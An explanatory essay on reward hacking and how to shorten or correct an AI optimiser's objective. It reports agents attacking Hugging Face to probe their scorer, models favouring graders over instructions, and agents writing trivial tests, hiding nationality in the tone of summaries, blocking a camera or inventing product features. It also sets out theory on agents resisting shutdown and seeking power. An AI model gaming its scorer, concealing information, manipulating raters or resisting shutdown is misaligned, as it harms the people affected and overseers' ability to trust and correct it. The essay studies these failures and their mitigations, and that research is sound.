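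The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero describes this as an apparent attempt to cheat on the agents' tests. METR, which published its own investigation in August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Here the problem was an exploitable scorer, and the attack harmed a company that had no part in setting the task.

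We can't tell from an incident alone why these agents learned how their scorer worked. They may have wanted a high score above all else, or they may have had some other goal that depended on passing. Training might also have reinforced this behaviour as a habit.

Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then tested them when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its original training progressed. This is evidence that reward can shape what a model aims for as well as its habits, although it concerns one model and a deliberately constructed conflict.

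METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. By the same reasoning, a later model that appeared to cheat much less could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

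## Does it help to shorten the optimiser's horizon?

If a model can learn to hide its cheating, developers can't rely on catching it, so some researchers want to remove its reason to cheat. Many exploits take several steps, and the early ones bring a benefit only later. An agent might weaken a test now so that it can pass the test tomorrow, or gather money and computing power to use next month. An optimiser that gains nothing from later effects has no reason to do either.

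### Three ways to shorten the horizon

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step of honest work. It can instead use a step to disable a check, which earns nothing but lets it earn more points at every later step. A designer could shorten the agent's horizon by using a low discount factor γ, setting a fixed end date, or training it only on an immediate score for each step.

| Method | When disabling the check pays, if later steps earn 3 points | If later steps earn 100 points |
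|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | γ is above 1/3 | γ is above 1/100 |
| Fixed end date | At least 2 steps remain | At least 2 steps remain |
| Immediate score only | Never | Never |

A low discount factor γ removes the incentive for small exploits, but the optimiser still gains from a large enough exploit because rewards beyond the effective horizon keep some weight.

An agent with a fixed end date of Friday gains nothing from having money to spend on Saturday or from still running then, but it may still cheat or resist shutdown on Wednesday. For the limit to work, the agent must also be unable to move the date. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a grid game in which pressing a button adds three steps, and ordinary learners often press it to reach a second coin. A calendar date would avoid this problem, but the end of an episode may not.

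Training on an immediate score works however large the later gain is, but only if the step that sets up that gain scores no better than honest work. It also gives the agent no reason to do useful work whose benefits come later, unless the score itself accounts for those benefits.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose such a score. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the return that follows it, so a reward at the end of a task can reinforce an action at the start. MONA judges the action at step i by

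rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward for that step and Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. To implement this, the researchers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run a standard training update. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model.

A MONA agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can gain from controlling the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent can gain from controlling later states and rewards too.

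MONA builds on the earlier three-state example, where a reward equal to each state's value guided a short-sighted optimiser correctly but trapped a far-sighted one. MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval equals the expected value of the next state under that policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the expected value under the expert's policy. These results assume perfect optimisation, and real overseers have to estimate the values.

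### What happened in the three tests?

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The researchers prompted the first model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When a problem asked it to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

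The test-writing score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the code then passes 80% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. The total is 0.9 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training reinforces trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so the agent has no incentive to prefer either kind. MONA's better tests therefore probably came partly from the model's existing habits.

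In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

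MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The designers therefore wanted MONA's lower score. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, since the ordinary agent still hid nationality in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

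The third test was a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. With accurate approval, an agent that planned one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When a network started out always blocking the camera, training it with MONA removed the behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

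Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons in between, counting the rewards of the next few steps before adding the approval. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating. A longer horizon was safe when the exploit took more steps. A designer who doesn't know what the exploit is can't use this relationship to choose a horizon.

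### Where should the approval come from?

Exploits can return if the overseer sees the outcome before giving approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone in a way that influenced the fixed model.

Approval is safest when the overseer bases it on whether they can see why an action would help. An overseer who consults a better forecaster can approve more ambitious plans, but this carries some risk. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores the action on that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

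*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from learned models in the camera grid. The approval was the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus that of cheating. The best run never cheated, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA with accurate approval never cheated and did the task 99.9% of the time.

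This is weak evidence for or against learned approval. Heath confirmed the original contrast from the released data and did not repeat the full neural-network training. The new runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. This overseer also learned from examples of cheating, while much of MONA's appeal is that it should work even when nobody can recognise the exploit.

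### Does patience lead agents to seek power?

Theoretical work on power-seeking gives another reason to consider short horizons. In this work, an agent's power in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

For example, an agent can shut down now or continue to a junction that leads to three other outcomes one step later. The junction has no reward, while shutdown and the three later outcomes each have an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The best of the three later rewards averages 0.75, so for an agent with discount factor γ, the chance that shutting down is better is 1 − 0.75γ. That is 25% when γ = 1 and 92.5% when γ = 0.1.

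The general results are less favourable to short horizons. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, proves that under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open tend to give an agent at least as much power at every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that short-sighted policies might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. Lowering γ may therefore change which resources an agent seeks but still leave it with a reason to seek resources.

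These theorems describe optimal policies, and "tend to" means that the result holds for most ways of rearranging the rewards among outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what would happen under most rearrangements.

In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar published another theorem, which links patience and shutdown more directly. It applies to any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer the best choice when γ is high enough. If training is equally likely to produce the original function or the swapped one, the agent has at most an even chance of favouring shutdown, and that chance falls as the number of such states grows.

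*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that both functions are equally likely. That assumption would mean that training doesn't influence behaviour in new situations, so an agent trained not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Modern models generalise better than that. The objection weakens the prediction that agents will resist shutdown, but the link between patience and resistance still holds for an agent that did learn such a reward.

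### What would a patient agent pay to avoid shutdown?

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that a more patient agent will accept a larger loss now to influence whether people shut it down later. For example, an agent that discovers facts might find five today and five tomorrow, written (5, 5). A patient agent might prefer (3, 8), giving up two facts today for three more tomorrow. If it also prefers (5, 5) to finding five facts today and then shutting down, it must prefer (3, 8) to shutting down after those five, so it would give up two facts today to keep running.

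An agent that prefers shutting down to (5, 5) would similarly give up something today to make people shut it down. If it is indifferent between the two, it would make some sacrifices in each direction. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed.
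- It can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive.
- It will accept at least one loss now for a larger gain later, and refuse at least one gain now because of a larger later loss.

With ordinary discounting, a more patient agent would sacrifice much more reward to prevent its own shutdown. If an agent with discount factor γ expects 1 point per step for as long as it runs, and would otherwise be shut down in ten steps, it would sacrifice up to γ¹⁰/(1−γ) points now to prevent the shutdown. That is about 0.002 points at γ = 0.5, 3.5 at γ = 0.9 and 90 at γ = 0.99.

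Thornley argues that making an agent impatient isn't a practical solution, because an agent that ignored everything after the next step would be nearly useless. MONA partly addresses this objection, because the overseer can supply the foresight the agent lacks. But if training on approval makes the agent behave as if it were patient, the theorem may still apply to it. Safety would then depend on the overseer having taught the agent not to interfere with the shutdown button, and Thornley doubts anyone could be confident of teaching this broadly and strongly enough.

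Another approach leaves the agent patient but doesn't assume that it can compare any two options. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. In small grid worlds, the agents chose almost evenly between short and long games and collected coins efficiently in each. This removes a reason to resist shutdown, but it can greatly reduce how many coins the agent collects. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that splits its choices evenly averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent gets 100.

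### What does a short horizon leave unsolved?

An agent whose reward ignores next month's outcomes isn't penalised for harm its work causes then. Under MONA, an overseer can disapprove of slow harms it foresees, such as a student becoming too dependent on her assistant to run an analysis alone. If the overseer doesn't foresee them, the usual remedy would be to score the assistant on the student's later performance, which would restore the incentive to manipulate that score.

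The overseer's approval is also a proxy. A MONA agent still gains from persuading its overseer that an action is good, and flattery takes only one step. Training on ratings of single replies already has a short horizon, yet models trained with the simulated users described earlier learned to manipulate them in conversations of one or two exchanges. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't fix this. In their programming test, an agent could also cheat in a single step by copying the expected answers into its code.

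They reply that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect, and that designers can shrink each step until the overseer can judge it accurately. This is plausible for code that copies its answers, but less convincing for flattery, which the rater may not notice.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that a model trained on short tasks may still learn long-run aims. Next-word prediction already produces models that write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training doesn't imply short-sighted behaviour. MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing early steps of an exploit, but a model with a long-run aim could earn approval at every step until it had a chance to act on that aim. The camera experiment shows that MONA can remove one known habit from a small network, but not that it would remove an aim that never lowers the approval the model earns.

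The commercial objection to MONA is that users want agents for long tasks. An agent trained with MONA can still work on them, but someone has to judge each step well, and the agent won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. A move that wins at Go is good even if nobody understands it, because the game has an exact score, but when the score is flawed, an incomprehensible strategy that does well may be either brilliant or an exploit.

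In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because they thought the possible harm was still limited and developers could probably detect and correct exploits. They did see a case for using it earlier where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitors to catch them all. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to assume that the harm is limited, although nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the attack.

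## How can an objective be made to track the long run?

A short horizon removes some reasons to cheat, but the student still wants to run her analysis in spring, and her assistant's objective has to reflect that. The company can ask for ratings later, predict the outcome from early measures, or revise the objective as results come in. If the score is still unreliable, the company can limit how hard the optimiser pursues it.

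### Judging the advice after the outcome

When users rate a conversation as it ends, they are partly guessing how well the advice will turn out, so the assistant can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to remove this incentive by showing raters the consequences of the advice before they rate it. Exposing people to real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so they use a language model to simulate what the user does next and how it turns out.

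The method was tested on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three options. The chatbot could see the options' features, but the user had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67.

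Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on immediate ratings, and it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. A 70-billion-parameter model played the users and simulated the outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on ratings given after the simulated users had seen the outcomes produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but raised true utility to 0.18.

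In a later study, 200 people each used one of two versions of a slightly larger chatbot to shop in one of ten scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
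| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the chatbots by immediate ratings would have found almost no difference. The study is good evidence that hindsight helps when the outcome is simple and arrives soon, but weaker evidence about outcomes that take months, because participants shopped for a requirement they had been assigned and learned the result in the same session.

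### What if the simulation is wrong?

The simulator doesn't have to see what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can therefore be useful even if it is inaccurate. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

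Random errors mostly weaken the signal. Suppose a good purchase should earn a rating of 1 and a bad one −1, but the simulator mixes them up 20% of the time. Their average ratings become 0.6 and −0.6, so good advice still scores higher. The order reverses only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator always treats one brand's televisions as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can earn high ratings by steering people towards that brand. If the simulator predicts that students with polished drafts will do well in spring, the student's assistant will learn to polish drafts. The assistant can't cause these errors, but training can still reward it for exploiting them.

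The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping it after N steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.97 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted reward left out after the simulation ends is at most about 1.5 for a 100-step simulation and 0.07 for a 200-step one. This limit does not include errors within the simulated steps.

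Accurate hindsight still relies on the judgement of someone the assistant may have influenced, such as Bob after he came to believe conspiracy theories. Hindsight also conflicts with MONA, which keeps outcomes from the overseer so that the agent can't gain by manipulating those outcomes.

### Predicting the outcome from early measures

Records of earlier students may predict what happens in spring better than a simulation. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures, called surrogates, into one forecast of a later outcome. An experiment records each person's treatment and early measures, while a separate data set records the same measures and the later outcome. They use the second data set to estimate the surrogate index, which is the later outcome expected given a person's early measures and background. The treatment's effect on this index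 is an estimate of its long-run effect.

For example, records might show that each extra quiz point predicts 0.5 more points on a spring test, and that each extra problem solved alone predicts 2 more. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises quiz scores by 6 points, but students solve two fewer problems alone. Its estimated effect on spring test scores is 6 × 0.5 − 2 × 2 = −1 point, so the company should reject it.

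The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would do with or without it.
- Surrogacy: once we know the early measures and background, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome.
- Comparability: the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in both data sets.

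Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California, with nine years of results. They hid Riverside's long-term results, and hid who had received training at the other three sites. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to give estimates close to Riverside's actual long-run effects. For average employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the nine-year results, about the same improvement as having 2.4 times as many participants.

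This result is impressive, but it covers only one kind of programme, and the assumptions may fail elsewhere. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies. A World Bank blog post gives the example of combining a job-training experiment in Guatemala with employment records from Mexico, where early employment might predict later employment differently than it does in Guatemala.

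Companies sometimes use a much cruder method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls the "autosurrogate". They take the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor, and treat the result as the long-run effect. The study notes that the short-run effect may cover only seven days. An update that flattered users would then look good in the long run if they liked it in the first week.

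An index fitted to predict long-term outcomes from short-term data can be a better objective than short-term revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, effects estimated from such a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

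### When a surrogate points the wrong way

Surrogacy, the assumption that the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures, is the hardest assumption to defend. The two data sets can't test it because neither records both the treatment and the later outcome. Athey and colleagues mention that smaller classes might raise earnings partly through skills that test scores miss. Adding more early measures helps with this problem, but not necessarily with hidden causes that affect both the early measures and the later outcome.

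For example, motivated students may solve more problems on their own and also keep studying until spring. Some of the effect of motivation would then look like an effect of solving problems, and the forecast would be too optimistic for an assistant that made students solve more problems without motivating them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden causes can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another way to estimate long-term effects when such causes are present.

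Medicine provides a more serious warning. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed these beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) gave patients either one of these drugs or a placebo, after checking that a drug could suppress their extra beats. In the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991).

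The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in another way, probably by causing more dangerous rhythms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, reports that the drugs made death from an irregular rhythm 3.6 times as likely. An index fitted to untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths. The trial found the harm because it counted deaths as well as extra beats. The review also warns that doctors have often applied the result to heart patients unlike those in the trial, though it is doubtful that the two groups are comparable.

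Optimisation makes surrogacy even less likely to hold. A company that tests one change can consider whether it might affect the outcome other than through the early measures. An optimiser that searches thousands of changes for the highest index will favour any that raise the early measures without the later benefit, such as having an assistant drill students on the quiz. An index is therefore safer for evaluating a few changes than as a training reward. In both cases, the company should later compare its forecasts with what happened.

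### How often does the objective need revising?

If the company can't predict every effect, it can watch what the optimiser does and change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person sees the state at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the optimiser off. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching the optimiser off immediately, because it might destroy an omitted feature for a tiny gain on the proxy. They therefore assume that the optimiser doesn't waste resources, so it lowers an omitted feature only to improve the ones in the proxy.

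The person puts the most sensitive features in the proxy, meaning those that add the most true utility for the resources they use. Near the current state, any gain on this proxy also raises true utility. The guarantee holds if the person updates the proxy before the optimiser can leave this region:

time between updates ≤ distance to the edge of the region / optimiser's maximum speed.

On the recommendation platform described earlier, revenue and engagement belonged in the proxy at first because they were easier to raise than diversity and well-being. Suppose the optimiser raises each by 0.1 a day. True utility climbs from 18 to its peak of 20 after 20 days, when diversity and well-being have fallen to the same level as revenue and engagement. It is back at 18 after about 37 days. A monthly check would come after the peak but early enough to stop true utility from falling below its starting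 value. If the optimiser were ten times faster, true utility would drop to 14.1 in about four days, long before the first monthly check.

Checking late does more harm when changes are irreversible. On day 37, diversity and well-being are down to about 2.3 each. If both can recover, the person can switch to a proxy that rewards them and bring the platform back to 20. If the users who left won't return, the platform can reach 18 at most, and after a few more days that limit falls to 14.1. The guarantee holds even for irreversible changes if the updates come in time, because every step is then an improvement. But those steps can still rule out a better state that the platform could have reached by another route.

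Another option is to forbid the optimiser from changing omitted features. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, and the platform uses spare resources to reach 19.5 before it has to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state in their model. In practice, protecting many features that nobody has written down is difficult.

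Updating also requires the person to see the damage in time. If a decline in well-being takes two months to appear, daily checks won't help. The person would need an early measure that predicts the decline and satisfies the surrogacy assumption.

### What if the agent stays unsure of the goal?

An agent that treats its stated objective as certain has no reason to wait for an update. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The agent tries to maximise that reward and learns about it from what the person does. The direct learner that asked whether to collect rocks or diamonds worked in much the same way.

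Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the agent lets the person approve or stop the plan, and the person always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent gains by leaving the person in control.

As with the direct learner, the incentive to defer weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If it thinks the plan has a 90% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 7 and asking is worth 9. But if the person decides wrongly 20% of the time, asking is worth only 6.8, so the agent acts without asking. An agent that expects to learn nothing more from the person also gains nothing by deferring.

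An uncertain agent has more reason to ask before it acts when the action is irreversible. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. Asking a perfect judge first raises the expected value from 7 points to 9. If the agent could instead try the plan and undo any harm, losing only 1 point when it did so, trying it would be worth 8.9 points, and asking first would add only 0.1.

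These results hold only if the agent considers the true goal possible and interprets the person's behaviour correctly. If it has ruled out the true goal, more answers may only make it more confident in a wrong one. Standard assistance games also keep the person's reward function fixed, so they don't determine which version of Bob the agent should serve.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

When people can't correct the objective quickly enough, a designer can limit how far the optimiser pushes it, for example by stopping early. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose another method in *Correlated Proxies*, starting from a definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the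 base policy.

Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But in a traffic simulation, self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the slip roads onto a motorway. Cars already on the motorway went faster, while those on the slip roads never reached their destinations. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so observing normal driving would not reveal this failure.

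Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy reaches each combination of state and action by how often the base policy does, averaging that ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. If r is 0.9 and the proxy rises by 1 standard deviation, the true reward is guaranteed to rise as long as χ² is below about 5.3. If r is 0.5, the same guarantee requires χ² to be below about 1.3.

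The usual KL penalty takes the logarithm of these ratios, so rare, extreme departures barely increase it. The earlier policy that gave absurdly high-scoring replies once in every 100,000 conversations has a KL divergence of only about 0.0003, but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

The new penalty applies to states as well as actions, which matters more over a long horizon. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step because the proxy counted the cost of insulin. Over time, these small differences moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot trained on single replies, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent.

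The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better. The figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
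| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, the new penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, while the usual penalty achieved none. In the pandemic task, the new penalty achieved only about 11%. These results are somewhat better than a designer could expect in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength from an estimate of r.

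Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak and instead train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their lower bound is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

With r at 0.9 and both χ² and the proxy gain at 1, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 under the earlier bound. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so the new one guarantees a larger improvement but not in more cases. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards in five environments.

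Both methods need a good base policy and a realistic value of r. Neither gives any guarantee about states the base policy never visits, so both can rule out a useful new strategy along with the exploits. If the base policy already causes a slow harm that the proxy misses, staying close to that policy may preserve the harm.

### Settling for good enough

A quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits departures from a base policy. It ranks the actions the base policy might take by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that the base policy rarely takes them.

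In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, a few with enormous scoring errors, a maximiser would always pick a wrongly scored reply, while a quantiliser with q set to 1% would do so only one time in ten.

For a quantiliser making a single choice from the top fraction q of options, the χ² used in the penalty on unfamiliar states is 1/q − 1. If the proxy scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.9, the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees an improvement for q down to about 4%, whatever the pattern of errors. A smaller q may still help, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

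The protection weakens over long tasks if the agent quantilises each step separately. With q at one half, a harmful sequence of ten steps can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but the base policy must then produce good long plans often enough for the top fraction to be useful.

An aspiration-based agent aims for a set level of expected return instead of the highest possible. The approach builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. An agent with a target of 3 units of timber would cut the ever-growing stand after about 23 years instead of waiting forever.

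The designer needs some knowledge of the true utility to pick the right target. On the recommendation platform, that target is 10 for revenue and engagement combined. A moderate target also doesn't determine how the agent reaches it. An assistant that aims for an average rating of 4 out of 5 could reach it by teaching well or by flattering some of its users.

### Which approach addresses which gap?

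| Kind of gap | Approaches that address it | What they leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The score omits something | Hindsight feedback, surrogate indices, regular updates | Effects that nobody simulates, measures or notices in time |
| The score has rare, large errors | Penalties on unfamiliar states, quantilisers, early stopping | Errors that are common in ordinary behaviour |
| The score treats means as ends | Hindsight feedback, potential-based shaping | Learned rewards that already mix the two |
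| Later outcomes count too little | Longer simulations, surrogate indices | Outcomes beyond the simulation or the records |
| The agent abandons its plan | Commitment to the original plan | Events that the plan did not foresee |
| People's goals change | Regular updates, assistance games that allow for change | Changes that the optimiser itself caused |
| The agent can exploit its scorer over several steps | MONA | Exploits that take a single step |
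| The model learned a different goal | More varied training, checks on its behaviour | Goals that differ only in situations nobody tested |
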